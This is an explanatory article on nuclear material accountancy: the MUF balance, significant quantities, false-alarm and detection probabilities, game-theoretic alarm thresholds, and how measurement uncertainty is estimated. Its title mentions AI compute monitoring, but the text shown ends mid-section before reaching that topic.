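# False-alarm probabilities in nuclear material accountancy, and their use for monitoring AI compute

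## What a nuclear material balance is and why it rarely comes to zero

Nuclear material accountancy is bookkeeping for uranium, plutonium and thorium. A plant's operator records what comes in and goes out, calculates from those records how much material should be on site, and then measures how much is there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the operator's figures, because plutonium that leaves a civilian plant unnoticed could end up in a weapon. In plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, the expected and measured amounts almost never agree, even when nobody has taken anything. Inspectors therefore need a rule for how large a gap must be before they treat it as a warning. Any such rule will sometimes raise an alarm when nothing has been taken, and the chance of that is the rule's false-alarm probability.

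### Who keeps the books

The legal basis is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The five parties that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) are the nuclear-weapon states. Every other party has promised not to acquire such weapons and to accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Each of these states concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, based on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists usually call INFCIRC/153.

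The stated objective of IAEA safeguards is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear ...", together with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Material accountancy is the fundamental measure, and others such as seals and cameras complement it. After their checks, inspectors must report how much material is unaccounted for in each accounting area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy of that amount. This requirement allowed from the start for an amount other than zero.

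Diversion here means the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons or "for purposes unknown". The IAEA (1985) explained in a booklet on its inspection practice that, because the definition includes unknown purposes, the agency does not have to find out what became of diverted material or whether anybody is building a bomb with it.

The operator measures the transfers, keeps the records, takes stock periodically and draws up the balance. The state must run a national accounting system. It must report changes in stock to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred, and a full material balance within 30 days of each stocktaking. The IAEA then audits the records, takes its own measurements and samples, and sends the state its conclusions for each area. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the operator, the state and the IAEA should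 each test the amount unaccounted for against its estimated uncertainty.

This audit is slightly odd because the state has volunteered for it and is also the party that might be cheating. The IAEA's 1985 booklet compares it to airport security, where staff have to assume that any bag might contain a prohibited item, without suspecting any particular passenger. Inspectors likewise start from the working hypothesis that diversion is possible in every country, at a low probability, and look for evidence of it.

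The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) also compares nuclear material accounting with financial accounting, but warns that the differences are vast. The most troublesome difference is that a cashier can count banknotes exactly, whereas the operator of a plutonium plant has to weigh a powder, take a sample and send it to a laboratory.

### The equation, with a toy plant

A balance covers a defined area over a defined period. The area, called a material balance area, can be a whole plant or part of one. It must be possible to determine the amount of material in each transfer into or out of the area and, when necessary, the stock inside it. Under the model agreement, the IAEA uses the plant's design information to set these areas and matches their size to how accurately a balance can be closed. To protect a commercially sensitive process step, a state can ask for a special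 area around that step alone.

Each balance covers a material balance period, which runs from one physical stocktaking to the next. The stock the operator finds at the end of one period is the opening stock for the next.

Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the book inventory minus the physical inventory at the end of the period. The usual formula, as it stands on the U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* page, is:

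MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning. X is the sum of all increases, such as receipts from other areas, imports, and plutonium newly made in a reactor. Y is the sum of all decreases: shipments, exports, waste that the operator has measured and discarded, and material that has turned into other elements or isotopes through radioactive decay or nuclear reactions. The expression in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. PE is the physical inventory at the end, the sum of everything the operator has measured or estimated to be on hand.

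A hypothetical plant begins the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. Its book inventory is 40 + 200 − 190 = 50 kg. At the end of the year the operator takes stock and finds 48.5 kg. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 50 − 48.5 = 1.5 kg.

The book figure comes from measurements, just as the physical figure does, so the 1.5 kg difference need not be missing material. The 200 kg of receipts is the sum of many weighings and laboratory analyses, each a little off, and so is the 190 kg of shipments. In the opening chapter of *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards* (Pillay, 1989), a training manual from Los Alamos National Laboratory, J. T. Markin gives the balance in two versions. The first uses the true amounts and must balance exactly, because mass is conserved. The second, which is the one a plant can actually use, puts quotation marks around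 every term because the operator has only estimates.

Markin treats a measured value as the true value plus an error. Put that into the formula and it becomes:

MUF = L + (e_PB + e_X − e_Y − e_PE)

Here L is the plutonium that left without a record or sits somewhere nobody measured, and each e is the error in one of the four terms. An operator who overstates receipts by half a kilogram raises MUF by half a kilogram, and one who overstates shipments by the same amount lowers it. Nobody can observe L or the errors separately, only their total. The 1.5 kg in the toy plant could be 1.5 kg of missing plutonium with errors that cancel, no missing plutonium and 1.5 kg of error, or a loss of 4 kg offset by errors totalling −2.5 kg. For the same reason, a MUF of exactly zero does not prove that everything is there.

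### Counting items and weighing powder

At most reactors, and at the stores for their fuel, MUF should be zero. These are what the IAEA calls item facilities, where the material stays in separate, identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies or sealed containers, that nobody opens on site. Inspectors count the units, check their identities and confirm that they are intact. An undisturbed seal can be enough evidence that a container still holds what the records show, while a container with a damaged seal is suspect until someone has investigated. The recorded plutonium content of a unit may be slightly wrong, but the error cancels because the same figure is added to the books when the unit arrives and subtracted when it leaves. A nonzero MUF is therefore a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that somebody should investigate.

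Bulk-handling facilities are the hard case. They process material in loose form, or in large numbers of small pieces such as fuel pellets that carry no individual identity in the accounts. There are four main kinds:

- Conversion plants change the chemical form of the material, for instance turning uranium concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, the feed for enrichment.
- Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions readily.
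- Fuel fabrication plants make fuel for reactors out of uranium, or out of a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides.
- Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium and the remaining uranium.

A single site can use both kinds of accounting. In a fuel factory, for example, the IAEA may define one balance area for powder processing and another for the hall where workers assemble and store finished fuel. Only the powder area will then have a MUF that is hard to interpret.

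According to the IAEA's glossary, a non-zero MUF is expected for a bulk area. One cause is measurement error, which would occur even in a perfectly run plant. Another is hold-up, the material left in pipes, filters, ducts and gloveboxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves for handling plutonium) after the plant shuts down. Operators clean out what they can before they take stock. Some of the rest comes loose only during later maintenance, and some, such as material plated onto the walls of fixed piping, may stay there until the plant is dismantled. Operators can estimate hold-up from models of the equipment, but these estimates are usually much less certain than ordinary accountancy measurements.

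Waste adds to the gap because the plutonium in it is hard to measure. If the operator underestimates how much has left the process as waste, the difference appears as MUF. Clerks also enter wrong numbers, and accidents cause losses that nobody measures. A 1985 IAEA booklet lists the causes of MUF as measurement limits, unmeasured stock, unmeasured losses and, "conceivably, diversion". It attributes most anomalies of all kinds to innocent causes such as recording or measurement errors, but gives no count of cases to support this general judgement.

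### When the plant seems to gain plutonium

MUF can also be negative, when the operator finds more material than is on the books. This is called a "gain", although no plutonium has been created. Suppose the 1.5 kg unaccounted for in the toy plant was all dust in the ventilation ducts. The next year opens with 48.5 kg on the books, and the plant again receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg, so the closing book inventory is 58.5 kg. Before the stocktaking, workers clean the ducts and recover the dust. If every measurement is right, they find 60 kg, and MUF is −1.5 kg.

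An error in the first stocktaking would have had the same effect. If the scales had read 1.5 kg too low that year, the second year would have started from too small a figure and ended with an apparent gain. According to Markin's chapter, infrequent and inconsistent clean-outs cause this kind of unexplained swing in a plant's balances. A negative MUF is therefore fairly ordinary, and it does not prove that no material was taken. If somebody removes 1 kg in a year when the errors add up to −2.5 kg, the books will show a gain of 1.5 kg.

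### How much matters

The agreements aim at detecting the diversion of "significant quantities", and the model text of 1972 attaches no number to the phrase. The IAEA has since done so. A significant quantity (SQ) is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. The agency's current values are:

| Material | One significant quantity |
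| --- | --- |
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 t of thorium |

The SQ is an accounting quantity that includes the material a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose while converting the diverted material and manufacturing the parts. It differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction and depends on the shape and density of the material and on what surrounds it. The SQ figures do not follow from physics alone. The IAEA wrote in 1985 that it had settled on its numerical parameters, including the SQ, by "technico-political judgement and consensus".

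Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium, and thorium, have much larger values because nobody can make a weapon from them without first enriching them further or irradiating them in a reactor.

The toy plant's 1.5 kg is less than a fifth of an SQ of plutonium. That is somewhat reassuring for a single balance but much less so for a series, because six real losses of that size would total 9 kg, more than one SQ. Under the agreement, inspectors may check the causes that the operator and the state give for a MUF. They cannot treat every non-zero balance in a bulk plant as a suspected diversion, because practically every balance there is non-zero.

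A gap of 1.5 kg needs a quick explanation if the errors in this plant's balance rarely add up to more than 0.2 kg when nothing is missing, but it is unremarkable if they often add up to 2 kg. Before anyone sends an inspector back to the plant, a statistical test is needed to judge provisionally whether the 1.5 kg is noise or theft.

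## The two errors of the test: false alarms and missed diversions

Suppose that measurement errors alone would scatter the toy plant's MUF around zero with a standard deviation of 1 kg. Specialists call this standard deviation sigma-MUF, or σ for short. The 1.5 kg gap is then 1.5σ from zero. Whether that is enough to send an inspector back depends on how often the inspectorate is willing to raise a false alarm and how often it is willing to miss a diversion.

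### A claim that inspectors try to reject

Statisticians treat the question as a hypothesis test. They start with a claim, called the null hypothesis, and reject it only when the data would be very surprising if it were true. In material accountancy, the null hypothesis is that the true MUF is zero and the whole gap is error. The alternative is that an amount M is missing, so the true MUF is M.

To test the claim, an inspector has to know how measurement errors are distributed. The sum of many small independent errors, such as those in a balance, tends to follow a normal distribution (a bell-shaped curve), even if the individual errors do not. Burr, Bonner and colleagues use this result, the central limit theorem, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* to justify treating a measured balance as normally distributed around the true one. The observed MUF is then like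 one draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, centred on zero if no material is missing and on M if somebody has taken an amount M.

The inspector chooses an alarm threshold, s, and raises an alarm if MUF exceeds it. There are two ways for this to go wrong:

- Nothing has gone, but the errors happen to push MUF above s. The chance of this is the false-alarm probability, α. Statisticians call the mistake a type I error.
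- An amount M has gone, but MUF stays below s. The chance of this is the non-detection probability, β, and the mistake is a type II error. One minus β is the detection probability, and it has a value only for a stated M.

α is the chance of an alarm at an honest plant. It is not the chance that a given alarm is false, which also depends on how often anybody diverts.

### Setting the threshold

Converting α into kilograms requires two functions. Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies to the left of x. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so Φ(0) = 0.5, and Φ(2) is about 0.977. The function z is the inverse of Φ, so z(p) is the point with a share p of the area to its left. The values needed here are z(0.90) = 1.282, z(0.95) = 1.645 and z(0.99) = 2.326.

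If nothing has gone, MUF divided by σ follows the standard curve. The chance that MUF stays at or below s is therefore Φ(s/σ). The inspector wants this chance to be 1 − α:

Φ(s/σ) = 1 − α

Applying z to both sides and multiplying by σ gives the threshold:

s = z(1 − α) × σ

With α at 5% and σ at 1 kg, the toy plant's threshold is 1.645 kg, so a MUF of 1.5 kg raises no alarm. If the inspector accepted a 10% false-alarm rate, the threshold would be 1.28 kg and the same MUF would raise an alarm. If better instruments halved σ to 0.5 kg, the 5% threshold would drop to 0.82 kg, well below that MUF.

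This test is one-sided because only a loss can trigger the alarm. A two-sided test also reacts to gains, so it divides α between the two ends of the curve. At α = 5%, the limits are 1.96σ above and below zero. The IAEA glossary describes both forms and gives ±2σ and ±3σ as the typical limits for judging whether a MUF is statistically significant. If nothing has been diverted and the errors are normally distributed, 4.6% of balances fall outside ±2σ and 0.27% outside ±3σ. These rates halve if only losses count. Burr and colleagues likewise put the usual alarm level between two and three standard deviations.

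Testing for gains as well as losses makes the test less likely to detect a loss. With σ at 4 kg and α at 5%, a one-sided test detects a loss of 8 kg 64% of the time, while a two-sided test detects it 52% of the time. Someone interested only in theft would choose the one-sided test, but a large gain may still deserve an inquiry.

### The chance of catching a given loss

If M has gone, the bell curve has the same width but its centre is at M. MUF minus M, divided by σ, now follows the standard curve, so the chance of an alarm is 1 − Φ((s − M)/σ). The curve is symmetrical, which makes this equal to Φ((M − s)/σ). Putting in the threshold gives the formula that Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, use for a single balance:

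detection probability = Φ(M/σ − z(1 − α))

If M is zero, the formula gives α, as it should, because any alarm is then a false alarm. If M equals the threshold, the formula gives 50%, so an inspector whose threshold is 6.6 kg will miss a theft of 6.6 kg half of the time. People who read the threshold as the smallest detectable theft may not expect this.

The formula also gives the smallest loss that a test can reliably catch. For a detection probability of at least 1 − β, the bracket has to be at least z(1 − β), so:

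M ≥ (z(1 − α) + z(1 − β)) × σ

For a 5% false-alarm probability and a 95% detection probability, M must be at least 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 times σ. The factor is 2.93 for 5% and 90%, and 3.61 for 1% and 90%. Inspectorates choose these percentages by judgement, and no pair is mathematically better than another.

Applied to one significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, the three factors mean that σ can be at most 2.4 kg, 2.7 kg or 2.2 kg. This table shows what happens to an 8 kg diversion when σ is smaller or larger than that:

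| σ | Threshold, α = 5% | Detection, α = 5% | Threshold, α = 1% | Detection, α = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 kg | 3.3 kg | 99% | 4.7 kg | 95% |
| 4 kg | 6.6 kg | 64% | 9.3 kg | 37% |
| 8 kg | 13.2 kg | 26% | 18.6 kg | 9% |

With σ at 8 kg and α at 1%, the threshold is more than two significant quantities, and the test misses a diversion of one significant quantity nine times out of ten. If the operator is honest, this plant gets a false alarm in one balance out of a hundred, the same as the plant in the top row. You therefore can't judge how good the accounting is from the false-alarm probability alone.

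For a given plant and a given M, the inspector can reduce one error rate only by increasing the other. If σ = 4 kg and M = 8 kg, the test misses 24% of diversions at α = 10%, 36% at 5%, 63% at 1%, and 86% at 0.1%. With the threshold at 4 kg, halfway between the two curves, both error rates are 16%, and any other threshold raises one of them.

Lowering σ reduces both errors. If σ falls from 4 kg to 2 kg and the threshold stays at 4 kg, both error rates drop from 16% to 2.3%. *MUF and SigmaMUF*, Sandia National Laboratories' guide to software for analysing balances, illustrates this with two pictures. In the first, two bell curves overlap heavily. In the second, the curves are narrower and barely touch, though their centres are the same distance apart. Some statistical techniques use the data better than others, but the guide concludes that the uncertainty limits them all.

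### Fixing the false-alarm rate first

The standard way to handle this trade-off comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked together around 1930. The tester first sets the largest tolerable false-alarm probability, α, and then looks for the test with the highest detection probability among those whose false-alarm probability is at most α.

Neyman and Pearson also proved which test that is. For each possible value u of MUF, compare how likely u would be if M had gone with how likely it would be if nothing had gone. The best test raises the alarm where this ratio is highest. For two bell curves of equal width the ratio is

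exp((M × u − M²/2) / σ²)

and it rises steadily with u, whatever M is. The best test for a single balance is therefore just a threshold on MUF. It is the same threshold for a theft of 2 kg as for one of 8 kg, so the inspector does not have to guess how much a thief would take. The detection probability still depends on M, of course, but the decision to raise an alarm does not.

Much of the case for this practice is that it needs little information. An inspector can compute the threshold from σ and α alone, without estimating how likely a state is to cheat or how much harm a missed diversion would do. No international agency could publish estimates of how likely its own members are to cheat. The same α can apply to every country, which matters in a system that treats diversion as possible everywhere and accuses no country in advance.

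It also protects the operator. An alarm can lead to a shutdown, a repeated stocktaking and unpleasant questions, even when the operator has diverted nothing. Höpfinger's *Criteria for Action Levels for Inspection Based on a Game Theoretical Model* requires a safeguards system to have a "negligible" chance of declaring a false alarm under normal management.

A fixed α also helps the inspectorate by making its workload predictable. A hundred balances at honest plants produce about five false alarms at 5% and about one at 1%. According to the IAEA's glossary, α is chosen before the test and kept small, for example 1%, to minimise the number of false anomalies the agency has to investigate.

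The drawback of fixing α, as the table above shows, is that β then depends on σ. A plant with poor measurements has the same false-alarm probability as a plant with excellent ones, but it is more likely to miss a diversion. A missed 8 kg of plutonium could become a bomb, while a false alarm leads to some weeks of inquiry. It seems strange to hold the probability of a false alarm at 1% and let the probability of a missed diversion rise to 91%.

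### Weighing the costs instead

The alternative is to choose the threshold by comparing what the two mistakes cost. Lathrop (1981), in *Performance Indices to Aid Nuclear Material Safeguard Management Decisions*, gives a simple rule, borrowed from signal detection theory. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that somebody has diverted material. The inspectorate should raise an alarm when

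p / (1 − p) ≥ (harm of a false alarm) / (harm of a missed diversion)

The harm of a false alarm is how much worse it is than correctly raising no alarm, and the harm of a missed diversion is how much worse it is than detecting the diversion. If the second harm is 1,000 times the first, an alarm is justified once p, the probability of a diversion, reaches about one in a thousand.

To use the rule on a MUF, the inspector also needs the chance of a diversion before seeing the balance, known as the prior. Write o for the prior expressed as odds, and R for the number of times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Combining Lathrop's rule with the likelihood ratio above gives a threshold of

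s = M/2 − (σ²/M) × ln(R × o)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The next table applies this to M = 8 kg and σ = 4 kg, with made-up but not absurd inputs:

| Prior chance that 8 kg has gone | Miss is worse by a factor of | Threshold | False-alarm probability | Detection probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.0 kg | 16% | 84% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 13.2 kg | 0.05% | 10% |
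| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | −0.6 kg | 56% | 98% |

The method gives a definite answer for each set of assumptions, but the answers vary widely. If the prior probability of diversion is a hundred times smaller, the false-alarm probability falls from 16% to almost zero. If a missed diversion is ten times worse, more than half of honest balances set off an alarm, including some in which the plant appears to have gained plutonium. Nobody can tell whether the chance of diversion at a particular plant is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, and people who agree on the physics could reasonably differ by a factor of ten on the harm from a missed diversion.

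Lathrop acknowledges that the value trade-offs in safeguards have no agreed objective basis, and he proposes to elicit them from the responsible decision makers in structured interviews. His paper is a sketch, which he calls "quick and dirty", and it contains no elicited values. It also gives the best reason not to follow the bottom row of the table. If an inspectorate keeps raising false alarms, its safeguards system may be dismantled, and then it will detect nothing. People asked about a single choice in isolation may well prefer a false alarm to a missed diversion, but the harm of a false alarm grows with the number of earlier ones, which a static calculation leaves out.

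The most developed proposal is by Siri, Ruderman and Dresher (1978), in *The Application of Game Theory to Nuclear Material Accounting*, written for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They thought the ordinary hypothesis test was unsuitable because it assumes that all uncertainty comes from chance, whereas a thief chooses how much to take and may know the threshold. They thought the false-alarm rate should follow from costs and benefits. They were concerned with theft from American plants, not diversion by a state. NRC guidelines at the time called for a shutdown and a clean-out inventory when MUF exceeded four standard deviations, with the standard deviation taken at its approved limit.

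They modelled a contest between a thief and a "defender", meaning the regulator and the plant together. The thief picks an amount to steal. The defender sees MUF, decides whether to alarm, and estimates how much to search for. The defender's total penalty is the price of the lost material, plus the cost of the search, the cost of a clean-out inventory if there is an alarm, and a penalty for misjudging the amount stolen, minus the value of whatever the search recovers. The thief tries to maximize this total.

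For a small plutonium fuel plant with σ = 0.3 kg and an assumed credible threat of 3 kg, the best fixed threshold was 1.91σ, or 573 g, which gives a false-alarm probability of 2.8%. Raising the threshold to 2σ increased the defender's expected penalty by less than half a percent, but raising it to 4σ doubled the penalty. So for this one plant, an elaborate weighing of penalties gave a threshold near the lower end of the conventional range, and its main practical result was to show that 4σ was far too lenient.

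The strength of this result depends on the inputs, and Siri and colleagues said accurate estimates of all of them were "difficult, if not impossible" to make. They valued recovering the full 3 kg at 600 times the cost of a clean-out inventory, or about $3 million if an inventory costs $5,000, which seems low for something they call a credible threat. They varied their inputs widely. The best threshold hardly moved when they varied the inventory cost from zero to six times their estimate, or when they raised the value of recovery above their chosen figure. It moved most with the penalty for wrongly concluding, after a large MUF, that a theft had occurred. This penalty covers things like bad publicity and the "cry wolf" effect of too many alarms, and is about the most subjective number in the model.

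### Should the thief know the threshold?

Siri and colleagues went further and suggested keeping the threshold secret, or deciding at random whether to raise an alarm after each stocktaking. In their model this halved the defender's penalty and cut the expected theft from 539 g to 131 g, but it tripled the false-alarm probability to 8.8%. A plant with a MUF between zero and half a standard deviation, which is an ordinary result, would face an alarm about one time in four. They noted that the legal and institutional consequences needed study. That need is greater if the plant belongs to a sovereign state that has agreed to inspections.

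Other game theorists have reached the opposite advice by giving the operator the option of being honest. Avenhaus and Zamir set out such a game with abstract payoffs. The operator gains 1 from an undetected diversion, loses b if the inspector detects it, loses a smaller amount h through a false alarm, and otherwise gets nothing. Honesty then costs the operator h × α on average, and diversion brings in β − (1 − β) × b. The operator prefers honesty as long as

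β < (b − h × α) / (1 + b)

False alarms appear on the right-hand side with a minus sign. Raising α lowers β, which strengthens deterrence, but it also makes honest behaviour less attractive, which weakens it. The inspector therefore cannot improve deterrence just by raising more alarms regardless of the evidence.

Their analysis splits the problem into two games. In one, α is fixed, the inspector maximises the probability of detection while the operator minimises it, and Neyman and Pearson's result gives the best test. In the other, the payoffs determine both α and the probability that the operator diverts. This largely resolves the dispute over method, because the threshold test is right for both sides, and they disagree only about how to set α.

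In equilibrium, where neither side would change its strategy alone, the operator must be indifferent between honesty and diversion, and this condition fixes α. For M = 8 kg and σ = 4 kg, suppose that the operator would lose as much from detection as it would gain from success (b = 1), and a fifth of that from a false alarm (h = 0.2). The equilibrium α is then about 2.3%. If the operator would lose three times as much from detection as it would gain from success, α falls to about 0.4%, because a heavier penalty deters diversion with less frequent alarms. The harm that a missed diversion does to the rest of the world affects only how often the operator diverts, not α. The inputs are no easier to obtain than Lathrop's, since somebody would have to estimate what a government stands to lose by exposure.

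This game still leaves some chance of diversion in equilibrium. According to *Decision procedures for safeguards systems*, the operator behaves legally with certainty if the inspector announces the procedure in advance. A publicly announced test just strict enough to satisfy the inequality makes honesty the better choice, and the operator can work that out. Siri and colleagues found secrecy valuable because the thief in their model has no stake in staying honest. A state under IAEA safeguards does have something to lose, so the announced procedure looks like the better fit, provided that the plant's σ is small enough to satisfy the inequality at a tolerable α.

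Lathrop suggests a more modest use of the cost calculation, keeping a politically fixed false-alarm rate and working out what it costs society. The threshold formula can similarly be run backwards, from a chosen α to the relative weight it implies for the two errors. Suppose again that the diversion is 8 kg, a bomb's worth of plutonium, that σ is 4 kg, and that the inspector thinks one balance in a thousand hides such a diversion. An inspector who uses α = 1% then acts as if missing the diversion were about 70 times as bad as a false alarm. With α = 5% the factor is about 275. On these assumptions, anyone who would accept many more than 70 false alarms to stop one such diversion should want α above 1%.

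## Measurement uncertainty, and stated against actual false-alarm rates

The threshold formula uses σ, which somebody has to estimate from the errors of every scale, tank gauge and laboratory method behind the balance. If the estimate is wrong, the real false-alarm probability differs from the one the inspector chose, and the inspector cannot detect the difference from a single balance.

### From a can of powder to sigma-MUF

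An operator calculates the amount of plutonium in a can of oxide powder by multiplying the powder's weight by the share of plutonium a laboratory found in a sample. For a tank of solution, the operator multiplies the volume by the concentration. The scale may be slightly off, the sample may not represent the whole can, and the chemical analysis has its own error.

If these errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add, a rule called error propagation. Suppose the relative random errors for a can are 0.02% in weighing, 0.1% in sampling and 0.15% in the assay, the laboratory's measurement of the plutonium share. The total is the square root of 0.02² + 0.1² + 0.15², or 0.18%, and it would still round to 0.18% with no weighing error.

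The same rule gives the variance of MUF:

σ² = σ²(PB) + σ²(X) + σ²(Y) + σ²(PE)

Shipments have a plus sign here, although the balance subtracts them, because an error in a subtracted quantity still adds to the uncertainty of the result. The formula holds only if the errors in the four terms are independent, and they often aren't.

The main complication is that errors come in two forms. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, the manual for Sandia's balance software, writes the usual model as

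measured value = true value × (1 + r + s)

The random error r takes a new value at every measurement. The systematic error s, such as a calibration error, keeps the same value until somebody recalibrates the instrument. Nobody knows that value, or they would correct for it.

Take 100 batches of 2 kg of plutonium, with a random error of 1% and a systematic error of 0.5% per batch. The random error is 0.02 kg on each batch. Some batches read high and others low, so the error in the sum grows only with the square root of the number of batches: 0.02 × √100 = 0.2 kg. The systematic error is 0.01 kg on each batch, always in the same direction, so it grows with the number itself: 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 kg. The systematic error is half as large on one batch and five times as large on the total. In general, the variance of a sum of n equal batches is

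n × (random error)² + n² × (systematic error)²

More measurements don't help much here. If the operator measured every batch four times, the random error would fall from 0.2 kg to 0.1 kg, but the systematic error would stay at 1.0 kg, so the combined error would fall only from 1.02 kg to 1.005 kg. Recalibrating independently every month helps more, because the twelve systematic errors would partly cancel over the year and leave about 0.3 kg. But if the technicians use the same reference standard each time and its certified value is wrong, all twelve calibrations will contain that error.

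The toy plant's σ can now be worked out instead of assumed. Let it measure everything in 2 kg batches with the errors above, and use different methods for receipts and shipments, so that their systematic errors are independent:

| Term | Amount | Random error | Systematic error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receipts | 200 kg | 0.20 kg | 1.00 kg |
| Shipments | 190 kg | 0.19 kg | 0.95 kg |
| Opening and closing stock together | 40 kg and 48.5 kg | 0.13 kg | 0.04 kg |
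| All terms | | 0.31 kg | 1.38 kg |

The change in stock has a tiny systematic error because the same instruments measured the stock both times. An instrument that reads 0.5% high overstates both stocks, leaving an error of only 0.5% of the 8.5 kg difference between them. If one method measured both receipts and shipments, most of their systematic error would cancel in the same way. Plants often can't do this because the material arrives in one chemical form and leaves in another.

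The total standard deviation is 1.41 kg, so the 1 kg assumed earlier was too low. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm probability rises to 2.33 kg, and the 1.5 kg gap is barely more than one standard deviation.

### Where the error figures come from

One source is reference standards, materials whose content a standards laboratory has certified. A plant's laboratory measures them repeatedly to see how far off its results are. Inspectors also calibrate their portable detectors on standards, but usually on only three to ten, according to Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017) in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*. They simulated 100,000 calibrations with five standards each and found that the textbook formulas predicted neither the bias nor the overall error well, so they recommend simulating the calibration instead.

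Tests on standards also understate a method's error, because real items differ from the standards. Inspectors can estimate the enrichment of uranium in a drum by counting the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits. Burr and colleagues report that physics-based estimates of this method's random error range from less than 0.5% to about 1%, depending on the study. Comparisons on actual drums of uranium oxide gave 2% to 4%. Container walls vary in thickness, powders are uneven, and conditions in a plant change. Statisticians call the error that the estimates leave unexplained "dark uncertainty".

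The comparisons on actual drums use paired data, in which inspectors remeasure randomly chosen items that the operator has already measured. Bonner and colleagues describe how the IAEA separates the inspector's errors from the operator's, using a method named after the statistician Frank Grubbs. Within one inspection, the two sets of measurements vary together because some items contain more material than others, and their covariance estimates this true variation. Subtracting the covariance from the variance of each party's measurements gives the variance of that party's random error. Comparing the averages of different inspections then gives the systematic errors. The method assumes that the operator has not falsified anything.

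The IAEA has more than 30 years of such pairs in a database. Its analysts use them to draft benchmark figures, outside experts review the drafts, and the result is the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). Each value is an error that a typical plant laboratory, or an inspector in the field, should be able to achieve on one sample or item under normal conditions. Some of them, as relative standard deviations:

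| Measurement | Random | Systematic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighing on an electronic balance, up to 20 kg | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Volume in the accountancy tank of a new, large plant | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Sampling the input solution of a reprocessing plant | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Plutonium in that solution, by isotope dilution mass spectrometry | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Plutonium in oxide powder, by titration | 0.15% | 0.15% |
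| Plutonium in a can of oxide, by neutron counter | 1% | 0.5% |
| Plutonium in a waste drum, by neutron counter | 10% | 5% |
| Uranium in pure compounds, by titration | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Enrichment of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, by laboratory mass spectrometer | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| The same, by handheld gamma detector on the cylinder | 6% | 3% |

For a reprocessing plant's input, the volume, sampling and assay values combine to a random error of 0.36% and a systematic error of 0.30% per tank. On 200 kg of plutonium, the systematic error alone is 0.6 kg. Errors are much larger for scrap. The target for sampling dirty scrap of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide is 10% random error, with no systematic value set.

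The targets go back to a list that a European working group drew up in 1979. The IAEA issued its first edition in 1993 and revised it roughly every ten years. According to *International Target Values*, by Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues at the IAEA (2024), the agency now reviews the values continuously with a network of more than 100 experts. The values are targets, not legal limits, and they describe a typical laboratory, so a particular plant may do better or worse.

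### One error figure or two

Most measurement laboratories follow a handbook, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM. They write the result as a function of its inputs (count rates, volumes, calibration constants), estimate the uncertainty of each input, and combine these into one total uncertainty. At the meeting that prepared the 2010 target values, there was what the IAEA calls "a passionate discussion" about this approach. Some participants asked why the target values came in two parts when the GUM gives one total. The evaluators answered that they need the two parts separately because they have to add up many results.

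For example, the total error on one of the 100 batches is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12%, or 0.022 kg. This figure alone is not enough to calculate the error in the sum, which would be 0.22 kg if the error were all random and 2.24 kg if it were all systematic. The correct value is 1.02 kg.

The meeting agreed to keep both parts and add a column for the total, but agreeing on the method took longer. Alique, Aregbe and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical error model-based and GUM-based analysis of measurement uncertainties in nuclear safeguards*, tried to give the two professions a common vocabulary. According to the IAEA, the paper concluded that the approaches are mathematically equivalent and serve different purposes. The algebra supports the equivalence, because a GUM user who records that any two batches share a covariance equal to the systematic variance gets exactly the formula for the sum given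 above. A laboratory certificate that gives only the total uncertainty omits that covariance.

The GUM approach calculates uncertainty from a list of known causes, so it misses any cause not on the list. Paired data include the effects of unknown causes, but they require many inspections and don't identify those causes. Bonner and colleagues also criticise the GUM for giving little guidance on calibration, the source of much of the systematic error. The IAEA now uses the two methods to check each other. If the paired data show a larger error than the GUM calculation, the calculation has missed a source of error.

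### The alpha you choose and the alpha you get

The threshold is z(1 − α) × σ with the *estimated* σ. The errors, however, follow the *true* σ. If the true value is k times the estimate, the actual false-alarm probability is

actual α = 1 − Φ(z(1 − α) / k)

For k = 1.3 and a nominal 5%, the bracket is 1.645 / 1.3 = 1.265, and the actual probability is 10%. More values:

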